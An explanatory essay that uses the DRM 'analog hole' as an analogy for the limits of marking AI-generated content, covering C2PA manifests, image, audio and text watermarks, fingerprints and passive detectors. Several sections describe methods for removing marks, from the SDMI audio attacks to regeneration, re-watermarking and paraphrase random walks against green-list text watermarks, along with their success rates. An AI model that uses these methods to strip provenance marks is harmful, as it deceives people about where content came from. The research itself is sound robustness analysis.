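# The DRM analog hole as an analogy for the limits of AI watermarking

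## What was the analog hole, and could copy protection close it?

The analog hole is a way to copy a protected film or song by recording it once a player has turned it into pictures or sound. Critics and researchers now use it as an analogy for the limits of marking AI-generated content. A company can hide a mark in the images, audio and text its models produce, or attach a signed record to them. But the mark or record may not survive if someone takes a screenshot, holds a microphone to a loudspeaker or rewords a paragraph.

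The analog hole is a problem for digital rights management (DRM), the technology that controls how a buyer may use or copy a digital work. The Motion Picture Association of America (MPAA), the trade body of the big Hollywood studios, defined it in *Content Protection Status Report III* (2002) as the gap that opens when protected digital content is converted to analog form, losing its protection, and then back into an unprotected digital file. Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, disliked the term. In a series of blog posts that includes Freedom to Tinker's *Analog Hole Bill Requires "Open and Public" Discussion of Secret Technology*, he called the ease of converting between digital and analog "just a fact about the universe", whereas the word "hole" makes it sound like a defect that somebody might repair.

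### From the encrypted file to the screen

To protect a film with DRM, the seller encrypts the file so that it is unreadable without the key, and adds a licence with terms such as "play once". The buyer's player, whose manufacturer has a contract with whoever runs the system, reads the licence, obtains the key and decrypts the film. It then sends an ordinary picture to the screen and ordinary sound to the loudspeakers. In *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution* (2002), Biddle, England and two Microsoft colleagues wrote that such a system must stop the customer from removing the encryption and passing the file on, cloning the player onto another machine, breaking the terms, or separating the terms from the film.

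All of those guarantees concern the file and the player, not the light that leaves the screen. People can't decrypt a signal with their eyes and ears, so any such system must end by producing an unencrypted picture or sound, which a camera or microphone can record. Stronger encryption doesn't prevent this, because the recording is made after decryption.

In the early 2000s, people often copied protected video through a cable rather than with a camera. Many homes had analog televisions, so a digital set-top box had to decode each programme and send it to the set as an analog signal. In testimony printed in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *The Analog Hole* (2006), Chris Cookson, the chief technology officer of Warner Brothers, said that programmes were protected as far as the top of the television but not over the last three feet of wire. Anyone could plug a recorder in there. Biddle and colleagues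 put the price of a suitable computer capture card at about $100.

Recapture means making a new file from content as a device displays or plays it. This loses some quality, but only once, because every later copy of the digital file is identical. By contrast, when people copied tape to tape, each generation looked worse than the last. Cookson described a recording from the analog cable as "nearly perfect". A camcorder recording in a cinema is worse, since it also picks up the angle of the seat and the noise of the room.

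### Attempts to close the hole

*A Promising Future*, a progress report by three MPAA engineers (Williams, Rajagopalan and Bauer, 2006), says that the original copy protection was people's lack of recording devices. Video cassette recorders ended that, and Macrovision sold the studios a way to spoil the recordings. An analog video signal has a short empty stretch between frames, the vertical blanking interval, which never appears on screen. Macrovision put pulses of excessive voltage there. The pulses had no effect on most televisions, but a video recorder has a circuit that adjusts to the strength of the incoming signal. The pulses made it adjust wrongly, so the copy swung between too bright and too dark. The US Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 required that circuit in new recorders, because a machine without it would have made clean copies. Hobbyists could still build a small box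 that blanked out the pulses, and shops sold similar boxes as "video stabilizers".

Macrovision worked by interfering with recording, while the schemes that followed relied on signals that devices could detect. People who cite the analog hole as a reason to doubt AI watermarks seldom mention that watermarks were the industry's answer to it. Encryption ends at the screen, but a watermark is part of the picture or sound, so it carries over into a new recording. It has no effect, however, unless someone builds a recorder or player that checks for it and stops when it finds it.

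The music industry tried first, through a consortium called the Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI), which wanted portable players to reject songs that had come off the internet. SDMI's plan combined a robust watermark, which survives conversion to analog, compression and a little added noise, with a fragile one, which does not. If a player detected the robust mark without an intact fragile one, that suggested someone had compressed a protected song, and the player would reject it.

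In September 2000 SDMI invited the public to break its candidate technologies, four of which were watermarks, and gave contestants about three weeks. For each watermark, it supplied one song with and without the mark, and a second song only with the mark. Contestants had to remove the mark from the second song so that SDMI's online checker could not find it, while keeping the song sounding the same. Felten's group at Princeton and Rice took part but turned down the prize money, which came with a confidentiality agreement. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Craver, McGregor and colleagues from the group report that they defeated all four watermarks.

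They started by comparing the marked and unmarked versions of the first song. One scheme added short bursts of sound around 1,350 hertz. The group defeated it by filtering out that frequency and, in a separate attempt, by shifting the pitch of the whole song by about a quarter-tone. A second cut notches into the spectrum near 2,800 and 3,500 hertz, which they filled with random values. They defeated a third by varying the timing of the music by at most 0.6 milliseconds. For the remaining scheme, they measured how marking had changed the first song and reversed the same change in the second, which took hardly any understanding of the scheme. There was some dispute about whether expert listeners could hear the damage, although both attacks on the 1,350-hertz scheme passed SDMI's own listening test.

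These were deliberate attacks, not cases of a mark fading in an ordinary re-recording. But SDMI had given contestants less to work with than a pirate would have, since a pirate can buy a player and take it apart. Stereophile's *SDMI Applies Legal Pressure to Suppress Hacks* quotes an April 2001 letter in which SDMI's counsel warned the researchers that publishing could expose them to legal action under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. IT World Canada reported that they presented the paper anyway that August, at a security conference in Washington. According to Felten, SDMI collapsed in 2002.

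That same year the film studios took up the idea. The MPAA's *Content Protection Status Report II* (2002) called robust watermarks on all audiovisual content "critical to beginning the process of closing the analog hole", and said the government would also have to make every analog-to-digital converter recognise the mark and respond to it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, had already attacked the plan in May, after the first report in the series, in a post carried on the Politech mailing list that accused Hollywood of trying to lock away general-purpose technology. The first step, a watermark for DVD players and drives, failed in committee. Most directors of the body that ran DVD copy protection supported a candidate, but the choice had to be unanimous, and the MPAA recorded that both computer industry representatives voted no.

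In December 2005, James Sensenbrenner and John Conyers introduced the *Digital Transition Content Security Act* in the U.S. House of Representatives. It would have banned the manufacture, import and sale of devices that digitize analog video unless they complied with two copy-protection signals. Damages would have ranged from $200 to $2,500 per device, and a wilful violation for profit could have brought five years in prison.

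The first signal, CGMS-A (Copy Generation Management System for Analog), consists of a few bits in the vertical blanking interval that encode rules such as "copy never" or "copy once". Felten explained in *CGMS-A + VEIL = SDMI ?*, on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, that these bits are easy to lose, because digital video has no blanking interval and a plain conversion drops whatever was in it. The second signal, VEIL (Video Encoded Invisible Light), is a watermark in the picture itself, which its developers had first used to let television programmes trigger toys. If a device found VEIL but no CGMS-A, it had to treat the rules as having been stripped, and could show the video but keep no lasting copy. If it found neither, the bill let it copy freely, so a person could escape the restrictions by removing both marks. Felten expected VEIL to be weaker than SDMI's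 watermarks, because a signal designed for toys would not have been built to withstand an adversary.

Outsiders could not easily check the watermark. When Felten asked for the specification, the vendor wanted $10,000 and a promise to keep it secret, which CITP's *Analog Hole Bill Would Impose a Secret Law* (2006) criticizes. Freedom to Tinker reports that a published summary of the vendor's tests covered ten unnamed alterations of the video. The most damaging alteration removed the mark 58% of the time, and viewers noticed a difference in the picture 29% of the time. The bill also exempted professional equipment while requiring protection that professional tools could defeat "only with difficulty".

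According to Next TV's *Fire In the 'Analog Hole'*, HBO supported the bill because CGMS-A protected a programme only if the device receiving it recognised the signal, and a representative of one set-top box maker did not know whether other manufacturers' products did. Opponents at the 2006 Senate hearing asked what harm the bill would prevent. Gary Shapiro, head of the Consumer Electronics Association, cited a claim on the MPAA's own website that 90% of pirated copies came from handheld camcorders, and an AT&T study that attributed 77% of the films on file-sharing networks to leaks by industry insiders. The two figures can hardly both be right, as Shapiro more or less conceded. The camcorder figure is also an odd one to cite against the existence of an analog hole, because filming a cinema screen is recapture. The bill would not have stopped that filming, since it regulated only devices that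 take in an analog video signal, and a camera pointed at a screen takes in light. In a written statement that Shapiro read out, Cookson said the technology was meant to let normal consumers know when they crossed a line and would not resist determined commercial pirates. Congress never passed the bill.

The studios got part of what they wanted by contract. Anyone who makes a Blu-ray player needs a licence for AACS, the encryption on the discs, and the licence can set conditions. Williams and colleagues list several, among them CGMS-A on every analog output, an end to all analog outputs after 2013, and a check for an audio watermark from a company called Verance. This watermark became known as Cinavia. (Verance had absorbed the firm whose patent Craver and colleagues matched to one of the SDMI schemes they broke.)

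A watermark could survive the analog hole. Cinavia puts a code in a film's soundtrack, with one code for cinema releases and another for home releases. A Samsung support page gives the example of someone who films a movie in a theatre and burns the recording to a disc. The cinema code is still in the sound, so the Blu-ray player blocks playback. Cinavia's own website lists camcorder capture among the things the codes are designed to survive. When AnandTech played a marked file on a PlayStation 3, playback stopped within seconds.

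Cinavia had an effect only in players with a detector, though. The abstract of *Workflows for Embedding Content Protection Watermarks in Theatrical Soundtracks* presents Cinavia as able to stop unauthorized copies "in compliant Blu-ray Disc players". Only the AACS licence required a detector, and only in players submitted for approval after 1 February 2012. AnandTech's *Cinavia DRM* names several media players on sale at the time that had no Blu-ray certification, such as the Popcorn Hour and the Boxee Box. These had no detector and played marked copies like any other file.

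### Why one copy is enough

Biddle and colleagues argued that even if nearly every recorder and player had complied, this would not have been enough. They made three assumptions: any widely distributed work will reach some users in a form they can copy, users will copy it if they can and if it interests them, and fast connections link users to one another. They called the resulting network the "darknet", which included both file-sharing services such as Napster and friends swapping discs.

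The first assumption guarantees a leak, because millions of customers will include an expert, or an insider who had the film before it was protected. The other two mean that the leaked copy will spread widely. People who download it need no skill because they don't have to defeat the protection themselves. The analog hole is one reliable way to get the first copy out, but the argument doesn't depend on it. DVD encryption failed without any analog step, when a program called DeCSS spread across websites and even T-shirts.

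How much a leak matters depends on how easily copies spread, a condition people tend to leave out when they repeat the argument. Biddle and colleagues wrote that even sophisticated DRM is useless when everyone can share instantly, but that even weak DRM is highly effective when people share only within isolated circles of friends. They expected real networks to fall in between, and they advised sellers to compete on price and convenience. They also noted that DVDs had sold far better than the industry had hoped, even though their encryption had been broken.

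Biddle and colleagues were more critical of watermarks than of encryption. DRM lets a computer play protected films in addition to everything it could play before, but a watermark detector only restricts what a computer can do, so nobody will choose one unless the law leaves no alternative. The detectors would also need a secret key, typically the same one in every device, and someone would extract it. On a personal computer, a user could replace the detection software. Hardware detectors would stop working within days of release, though their owners would expect to keep them for years. Biddle and colleagues concluded that mandatory detection was "doomed to failure". The experience with Cinavia suggests that they were too pessimistic about the signal, since the mark could survive re-recording, but about right on the economics, since people who wanted to play copies bought players that did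 not check for it.

### The techniques in question today

People now apply the analogy to four techniques for identifying AI content, and these differ a good deal in where the evidence sits.

A watermark is a signal hidden in the pixels, sound or wording of content, and reading it takes a detector. The VEIL and Cinavia watermarks concerned what a customer could do with a film, whereas an AI company's watermark indicates where the content came from.

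A C2PA manifest is a cryptographically signed record of a file's origin and edits, shown to users as Content Credentials. The format comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. The signature makes later tampering detectable. Like the CGMS-A bits, the manifest is separate from the picture itself, so a screenshot creates a new file without it.

A fingerprint is a short code that a company computes from the content and keeps in a database, so that it can match similar copies later. It adds nothing to the content, which leaves nothing to strip out, but a copy can escape by changing so much that its code no longer matches. (Biddle and colleagues use the same word for something else, an individual mark in each copy that identifies the buyer.)

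A passive detector is a program that uses unintended traces, such as statistical regularities in an image or text, to estimate whether the content is AI-generated. It needs no cooperation from the company that built the model. It can wrongly flag a real photograph or miss a fake one.

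## What do screenshots and re-recordings do to the marks on AI images, video and sound?

A screenshot does not carry over a picture's C2PA manifest, but much smaller changes also break the link between the two. According to C2PA's explainer of its own standard (2025), every manifest includes a "hard binding", which contains a cryptographic hash of the content. A hash is a short code that comes out completely different if a single bit of the input changes, so the manifest stops matching its picture after any alteration, even an invisible one.

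Social media platforms resize and recompress uploads, and C2PA concedes that platforms without support for its standard routinely remove or corrupt manifests. A manifest's signature can't keep it attached to the file. Many platforms also strip metadata to save space or protect privacy, according to Fritz (2026), *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Image and Video Content*, a study for the European Commission. A manifest often takes up more than 10 kilobytes, which can be more than the image itself.

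### How a watermark gets through

A watermark is more likely to survive a screenshot because it is in the colours that the screenshot copies. Its designers still have to make it readable after scaling and compression, and after glare and camera tilt if someone photographs the screen. They rely on redundancy and training to do this.

The hidden message is typically 30 to 256 bits long, while an ordinary picture has a million pixels or more, so an encoder can spread each bit over a large area. The detector doesn't need to recover every bit. On an unmarked picture it would get about half of them right by chance, so a much higher share is evidence of a mark. *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) required at least 23 correct bits out of 32, which happens by chance about 1% of the time.

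Detecting a mark takes fewer correct bits than reading its message. Some schemes add error-correcting codes, extra bits that let the decoder repair mistakes. But these codes typically fail abruptly when fewer than 90–92% of the raw bits are correct, according to Bulychev, Marchant and Rubinstein (2026) in *Watermarks Attack Watermarks*. SynthID, Google DeepMind's family of watermarks, handles detection and reading separately, so a file can register as watermarked even when its message is too damaged to read, according to Rijo (2026) in *Explaining SynthID*.

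Designers train two neural networks together. The encoder hides a message in a picture, a simulation of damage distorts the picture, and the decoder tries to recover the message. Each error adjusts both networks, so the encoder gradually learns to put the signal where the damage tends to spare it. To prepare for photographs of screens, designers simulate what a camera does. *Screen-Conditioned Watermarking Against Multi-Screen Collusion Attacks* (2026) describes one scheme, PIMoG, whose training included changes of perspective and lighting, random noise, and moiré (the wavy bands that appear when the pixels of a camera and a screen don't line up). Another scheme spreads its message over several regions, in case the photograph shows only part of the screen. *Sim-to-Real* (2025) introduced S2R, which tries to make the simulated damage more like that in real photographs. This training prepares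 a watermark for the distortions its designers thought of, but it may do little against others.

### Tests on screenshots and photographs of screens

Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026), in *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, generated 500 images and marked them with Pixel Seal, a 256-bit watermark from Meta. They simulated a screenshot by shrinking each image to 75% of its size, compressing it and enlarging it again. They could still read at least 90.6% of the bits correctly in every image. This was above their detection threshold of 75%, or 192 bits, which is itself eight standard deviations above the average expected by chance, so they detected the mark in all 500. A real screenshot may also include toolbars, captions and other pictures, which this simulation left out.

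Photographs of screens do more damage. *NiMark* (2026) compares several academic schemes by photographing a laptop screen with a Samsung phone from 30 centimetres away. The table gives the share of bits that the decoder got wrong, where 50% would be pure guessing, and the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which is higher when the marked picture more closely resembles the original.

| Scheme | PSNR (decibels) | Wrong bits, camera straight on | Wrong bits, camera 30° to the side |
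|---|---|---|---|
| StegaStamp | 33.07 | 1.13% | 1.27% |
| S2R | 42.27 | 3.51% | 6.68% |
| PIMoG | 36.06 | 6.94% | 8.27% |
| SRWSS | 33.98 | 12.4% | 22.97% |

All four marks survived in some form. Even SRWSS photographed from the side kept 77% of its bits, which is enough to detect a long message but too few for the error-correcting codes that Bulychev and colleagues describe. StegaStamp, which dates from 2020, was the most robust, but it also changed the picture most. Its squared error was roughly eight times that of S2R, a gap of 9 decibels, so designers still give up image quality for robustness. These results come from one screen and one phone at close range, and the marks would presumably survive less well in a photograph taken across a room.

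*NiMark*'s own method got only 0.46% of the bits wrong, and it alters no pixels. It ties a message to features the picture already has, so in practice it resembles a fingerprint more than a watermark. *TIACam* (2026) takes a similar approach, and its tests include screenshots and meme-style crops on varied backgrounds. It reports that the method could recover the message without first locating the original picture within the screenshot.

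SynthID matters more in practice than any of these schemes. By May 2026, according to Rijo, Google had put it on more than 100 billion images and videos, and OpenAI, Nvidia and the voice company ElevenLabs had adopted it. Google DeepMind tested the version it offers to partners against 30 transformations, including compression, cropping, rotation, noise and colour changes. When set to wrongly flag one unmarked image in a thousand, the detector found 99.72% of marked images overall, against 83.37% for the next best scheme. On the harshest combinations of transformations it found 98.06%, against 55.96% for the strongest rival.

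A screenshot is a mild combination of those transformations, so SynthID very probably survives one, as Rijo says it is meant to. The evidence that it survives a photograph of a screen is weaker, because none of the categories Rijo lists includes moiré or glare from a real display.

There is even less evidence for sound. When someone plays a clip aloud and records it, the loudspeaker and microphone each lose some frequencies, and the room adds echoes and noise. *Durable Content Credentials*, a post by the Content Authenticity Initiative, which promotes the standard, lists re-recording among the things a watermark can survive but gives no measurements. Cinavia's makers designed its code to survive recording by a camcorder in a cinema, but they had a whole film's soundtrack to mark, whereas a cloned voice on the telephone may last a few seconds. SynthID writes its audio mark into the waveform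 itself, and Rijo gives no detection rate for the mark after a clip is played aloud and re-recorded.

SynthID marks a video's frames and soundtrack separately. Google's checking tool can, for example, report a mark in the sound between the tenth and twentieth seconds and none in the pictures. This should help the tool detect marks in a video filmed off a screen, since it can check many frames as well as the sound, but Rijo reports no test of this.

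### Passive detectors and the "Analog Gap"

*AMMEBA* (Dufour, Pathak and colleagues, 2024), a study led by Google researchers, explains why photographing a screen can destroy the traces that passive detectors rely on. The new picture comes from a real camera, so its noise and lens characteristics are genuine and consistent. The screen, the air and the lens together distort the old traces in ways that are hard to model. A screenshot does less damage, but it may resize or recompress the picture, which also weakens some forensic methods.

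How much this lowers accuracy is less clear, because Dufour and colleagues describe the mechanism without measuring a detector before and after recapture. Detectors are fallible even under good conditions. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report by Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), speculates that Microsoft's own detectors might reach about 95% accuracy when the output comes from known generators and nobody has altered it to fool them. It also cites research in which off-the-shelf image detectors had precision below 70% on difficult test sets.

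Dufour and colleagues also counted how often photographs of screens turn up in practice. Their 83 raters classified images from 135,838 English-language fact checks, labelling an image "Analog Gap" if it showed a screen displaying something relevant to the false claim. Such images were uncommon (the scale on the chart of their frequency stops at 5%), and their share had been falling steadily for several years.

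The decline does not show that recapture is dying out. Dufour and colleagues counted screenshots separately, and they tentatively attribute the decline to more people having learned to take screenshots and record their screens. Screenshots of social media posts were especially common. The raters counted a screenshot only if it showed recognisable parts of an interface, such as buttons, so the researchers call their figures for screenshots "almost certainly an underestimate". The data also end in November 2023, only months after AI-generated images became common in fact checks. The detailed categories cover still images, although by then video featured in more than 60% of the fact-checked claims that involved media.

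Dufour and colleagues doubt that most people who photograph a screen want to defeat forensic analysis. Some don't know how to take a screenshot, and others are looking at a display they don't control. One image in the study's collection was a screenshot of a Facebook post of a photograph of a screen. The people involved may not have wanted to hide anything, but photographing the screen would have been enough to lose a manifest attached to the original image.

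### Removing a watermark on purpose

A person who wants to hide something has better tools than a screenshot. One is regeneration, in which another AI model redraws the picture so that it looks the same but has new pixels. Zhao and colleagues removed 98% of the marks made with RivaGAN, a scheme they regarded as resilient, and kept the PSNR above 30 decibels. Adding a StegaStamp mark leaves a picture at 33 decibels, which is not much better, although the two figures come from different images.

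They also proved that every mark that moves pixel values only a limited distance from the original has this weakness. A mark must be faint to be invisible, and regeneration can overwhelm such a faint signal while leaving the picture looking much the same. With enough disturbance, no detector, including any not yet invented, can keep both false alarms and misses low. The proof does not cover marks that alter what the picture shows. One of these, Tree-Ring, held up better in their tests, but it is not quite invisible.

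Tree-Ring did less well against an easier attack, in which Bulychev and colleagues added a second watermark on top of the existing one. They tested eight schemes, and their program had no information about which one had marked each picture. On a standard collection of photographs and matching AI images, with detectors set to a 1% false alarm rate, detection fell to between 3% and 5% for Pixel Seal, Stable Signature and Video Seal, 22% for StegaStamp, 28% for Tree-Ring and 46% for ZoDiac. Detectors still found WAM 86% of the time and RoSteALS 99% of the time, but fewer than 75% of the bits were correct, so the messages were lost.

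Re-watermarking reduced image quality only slightly. When the mark had been added after generation and the attacker knew the scheme, re-watermarking did less than half the visual damage of the strongest regeneration attacks and erased the mark at least as well. It also left the attacker's own mark in the picture, usually with about 99% of its bits readable, so the attacker could claim to be the source.

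Surviving a screenshot is therefore weak evidence that a watermark will resist an attacker. Pixel Seal kept at least 90.6% of its bits through Nemecek and colleagues' simulated screenshot, but an average of only 51% after a second watermark was added, about what guessing would give. StegaStamp kept almost 99% after recapture by a phone camera and 59% after re-watermarking. Recapture disturbs a picture regardless of where the signal lies, and designers can train watermarks to withstand that. A second watermark is a structured signal, and Bulychev and colleagues found existing schemes brittle against it.

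Sound has the same problem. Young and colleagues cite research that removed image and audio watermarks almost perfectly, with minimal loss of quality. They expect sophisticated attackers, such as states and organised criminals, to be able to defeat manifests, watermarks and fingerprints.

### Finding the lost manifest again

C2PA has a fix for when people do no more than take a screenshot, called durable Content Credentials. It uses a watermark, which is too small to hold a manifest but can hold a pointer to one.

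In the process the Content Authenticity Initiative describes, the company that makes the picture hides a watermark in it that contains a short identifier and indicates where the manifest is stored. The company calculates a fingerprint of the picture, adds the identifier and fingerprint to the manifest, and signs it. It then attaches one copy of the manifest to the file and keeps another on a server. If somebody later finds the picture without its manifest, a checking program reads the watermark, fetches the stored copy and verifies the signature. It also compares fingerprints to make sure that nobody has copied the watermark from another picture.

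If the watermark is gone as well, the program can search by fingerprint alone. Because fingerprints find near matches, C2PA recommends that a person review the result. The repair also requires a record of the picture on a server. The Content Authenticity Initiative says that a photojournalist with privacy concerns may not want any such record, and that person would have to do without the repair.

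Retrieving the manifest does not establish what it proves about the new file. Young and colleagues examined 60 combinations of results from manifest, watermark and fingerprint checks. The 20 that earn high confidence all require the file's exact hash to match the hash in a signed manifest, whether the manifest was still attached or was found through a watermark.

Consider how this scheme treats a screenshot of a picture that Microsoft's software has signed and watermarked:

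1. The checking program finds no manifest in the screenshot.
2. It reads the watermark, which has survived, and uses the identifier to find the stored manifest.
3. It calculates the screenshot's hash and compares it with the one in the manifest. The two differ, because the screenshot is a new file.
4. It looks up the fingerprint, which still matches because the picture looks the same. The fingerprint leads to a stored manifest too, and the hash fails again.

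The result is "media modified", with low confidence. If the fingerprint had failed as well, the result would have been "indeterminate", also with low confidence.

The scheme is strict because the program cannot distinguish an innocent screenshot from a doctored one. Young and colleagues point out that a small edit may change a picture's meaning without changing its fingerprint. A platform that recompresses uploads causes the same mismatch as a screenshot, so a stripped manifest can be restored with high confidence only if the platform left the picture data unchanged.

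Young and colleagues recommend that public checking tools consider showing only high-confidence results, and that forensic investigators have access to the rest. They worry that someone could make a trivial AI edit to a real photograph, so that a tool that reads only the watermark labels the whole photograph as AI-generated. That is a good reason for caution about what a mark means. But a member of the public who submits a screenshot might get no answer, even though the watermark survived and the program found the record. The exact hash shows only whether a file is the very one the company signed, which is narrower than what most people want to know. Someone who only wants to know whether an AI company's software had a part in the picture could learn that from the watermark.

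The surviving watermark can also expose a false manifest. Once an image has lost its original manifest, someone can attach a new one that does not mention AI. Nemecek and colleagues did this with their watermarked images, including those that had been through the simulated screenshot. A program that compared the manifest with the watermark caught all 2,000 contradictions. They also submitted one such image to the public Content Credentials checking website, which does not look for watermarks. The site warned that it did not recognise the signer but otherwise presented the image as a human edit.

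## Is paraphrase the analog hole of text?

Re-recording, the literal analog hole, does not remove a statistical watermark from text, because the watermark is in the wording. Someone can print a page, photograph it, read it aloud or retype it, and the words stay in the same order, so a detector can still find the watermark. Retyping would remove hidden characters or a manifest attached to the file, but a statistical watermark uses neither. Removing the watermark requires changing the words, so the candidate for an analog hole of text is paraphrase, which does this while keeping the meaning.

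Text has little room for a hidden watermark. Goedecke (2026) argues in *Text AI watermarks will always be trivial to remove* that a digital picture is full of noise the eye can't see, whereas readers notice almost any change to a sentence. Statistical watermarks get around this during generation, by influencing which word the model picks when several would work equally well.

### How the mark gets into the words

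Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, described the scheme that many later experiments attack. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each choice it gives a score to every token in its vocabulary, typically 50,000 or more. The watermark adds three steps:

1. A program uses the previous token and a secret rule to seed a random number generator.
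2. The generator splits the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list.
3. The program adds a fixed bonus to the score of every green token, and the model then chooses as usual.

The bonus makes the model more likely to choose a green word when several words would do, but it hardly matters when only one word fits, such as "Obama" after "Barack", because that word's score is already so far ahead. Predictable text, such as a standard line of code or a passage the model has memorised, therefore carries little of the watermark.

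The detector doesn't need the model. It uses the secret rule to work out the green list at each position, counts the green words and computes

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

where G is the number of green words, T the number of words scored and γ the green share expected by chance. The top line is the surplus of green words, and the bottom line is the standard deviation of the count in unmarked text. Kirchenbauer and colleagues set the threshold at z = 4, which unmarked text should exceed about 3 times in 100,000. With γ = 0.5, they detected 98.4% of marked texts of 200 tokens, and most of the misses were predictable texts.

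The false alarm rate is somewhat understated. A phrase gets the same colours each time it appears, so a human writer who keeps repeating a green phrase can build up a high score, unless the detector counts it only once. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) also reports more false positives from the z-score than the formula predicts.

### What a paraphrase does to the score

Suppose half the vocabulary is green at each step and every word is one token. A 200-word text would contain 100 green words by chance. If a marked text has 140, then z = 40/√50, or 5.7, and the detector finds the mark.

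A word's colour depends on the word before it, so the mark survives only where a paraphrase keeps both words of a pair together. Suppose a paraphrase keeps 30% of the pairs, or 60 out of 200. Of the 60 words whose colour is preserved, 70% are green, which makes 42. Half of the other 140 words are green by chance, which adds 70. The total is 112, so z falls to 1.7, which is too low for the detector to flag the text.

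After the same paraphrase, a 2,000-word text has 1,120 green words where chance would give 1,000, so z = 5.4 and the mark is detectable again. The surplus grows in proportion to the text's length, while the standard deviation grows only with the square root of the length.

In this example the detector needs about 100/f² words, where f is the share of pairs that survive. That is 100 words for an untouched text, about 1,100 if 30% of the pairs survive, and 10,000 if 10% do. Translation into another language should leave practically no pairs, in which case the detector would fail however long the text is.

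### Early tests of paraphrase

The first large tests fit this arithmetic. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models*, had GPT-3.5 and Dipper, a model built for paraphrasing, rewrite marked text. They measured the AUC, the probability that the detector scores a marked text higher than an unmarked one. It was above 0.999 before the rewriting. Paraphrase lowered it by 0.05 to 0.15 for texts of about 200 tokens. For texts that started at 600 tokens, it stayed above 0.9, even though GPT-3.5 cut them to about half their length.

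They also asked 14 graduate students to remove the mark while keeping the meaning and length, with $100 gift certificates for the three best. The students did better than either model, but the detector still found the mark after an average of about 800 tokens, at a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000.

These results are good for the watermark, but 800 tokens is roughly 600 English words, longer than most emails, product reviews and social media posts. An AUC of 0.9 also means that, given one marked and one unmarked text, the detector scores the unmarked one higher about one time in ten, which is too often to justify accusing a student of cheating. A person can also weaken the mark without rewriting anything, by pasting marked passages into human writing. When only a quarter of a 200-token text was marked, the AUC fell below 0.7.

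Passive detectors were less reliable. DetectGPT, which checks whether a model assigns a text a higher probability than slightly altered versions of it, did far worse than the watermark under every attack. There may be no lasting fix, because passive detectors rely on differences between human and AI writing that shrink as models improve. *Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) cites a proof by Sadasivan and others that such detectors are limited when the two kinds of text are statistically close.

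In the text equivalent of fingerprinting, the AI company stores everything its model writes and searches the store for near matches. In Kirchenbauer and colleagues' tests, this method detected paraphrases at least as well as the watermark did, but it did worse when watermarked passages sat inside longer human-written documents.

### Can any watermark resist rewriting?

Zhang and colleagues asked whether a better watermark could solve the problem. They call a watermark "strong" if an attacker with limited computing power can't remove it without making the output significantly worse, and they proved that no strong watermark is possible if two assumptions hold:

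- The attacker can judge quality, meaning how good a text is as a response to the prompt.
- The attacker can make small random changes that have a reasonable chance of preserving quality, and enough of these changes can lead from any good response to any other.

The attack is a random walk. The attacker changes a few words, keeps the change only if the text is no worse, and repeats this many times. After enough steps, the result no longer depends on the original text. It is in effect a random draw from all the good responses to the prompt, unaffected by the secret key. The detector will therefore flag it only about as often as it flags unmarked text. A usable detector has a low false alarm rate, so the attacker nearly always evades detection.

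In the basic version of the theorem, the attacker succeeds with probability about (1 − ε)/2, where ε is the false alarm rate. The factor of 1/2 comes from assuming that the walk works only for responses of at least median quality. If it works for almost all responses, the probability approaches 1 − ε. The attacker does not need the key or any knowledge of the scheme.

This theorem is the nearest thing to a formal analog hole. A DRM system has to show the film to be useful, which lets a camera record it. Similarly, a watermark needs many good responses to choose from, which lets the random walk move from one to another. If a prompt has only one right answer, the attacker has no other good responses to move to, but the model can't embed a watermark either. Stronger cryptography prevents neither the camera recording nor the random walk. The theorem is conditional, though, whereas pointing a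 camera at a screen works for any film.

Zhang and colleagues tested the attack on three schemes, using 200-token news articles. A small model replaced short spans of text, and a second model scored the quality. The average z-score for the green-list scheme fell from 6.2 to 1.6. When GPT-4 compared the original and attacked texts on a scale from −1 to 1, it preferred the originals by less than 0.1 on average. The small model could not have written the articles itself, since GPT-4 always strongly preferred the watermarked text to what the small model wrote unaided. Using longer texts restores detection after a single paraphrase, but it did not after this attack. As length increased, the scores of attacked texts levelled off while those of untouched texts kept rising.

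### Objections to the assumptions

Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues tested both assumptions in *Sandcastles in the Storm* (2025) and found them doubtful. To see whether a walk removes all traces of its starting point, they took two responses to the same prompt, altered one of them up to 1,000 times, and asked language models which of the two original responses the altered text came from. The models answered correctly in all 4,555 tests, although the hardest cases needed a stronger model.

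They then compared automated judges of quality with human judges on 795 altered texts. The best automated judge had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 77%, and its mistakes would add up over a long walk. They also doubt that every good response can be reached from every other. Turning *Star Wars* into *The Lord of the Rings* by small edits would probably produce incoherent mixtures along the way, which a strict judge would reject.

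Finally, they ran the attack against three schemes. KGW is the green-list scheme, SIR chooses which words to favour based on the meaning of the preceding text, and Adaptive marks only places where many words would fit. The first figure in each cell is the share of texts that lost their mark. The second is an estimate, based on human reviews, of the share that lost it and were at least as good as the original.

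| What each step changed | KGW | SIR | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word | 20% / 4% | 58% / 3% | 0% / 0% |
| Six tokens in a row | 32% / 23% | 37% / 9% | 2% / 2% |
| One sentence | 57% / 20% | 75% / 49% | 19% / 8% |
| The whole text | 44% / 18% | 46% / 14% | 45% / 18% |

The last row shows results for text paraphrased up to 100 times in succession. The averages across all attacks, including three not shown here, were 26% and 10%.

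So removing a mark while keeping the quality was considerably harder in practice than the theorem suggests. But a walk can remove the watermark without forgetting its starting point, so the test is stricter than an attacker needs. Sentence-by-sentence rewriting removed three-quarters of the SIR marks even though the models could still identify the source of every text.

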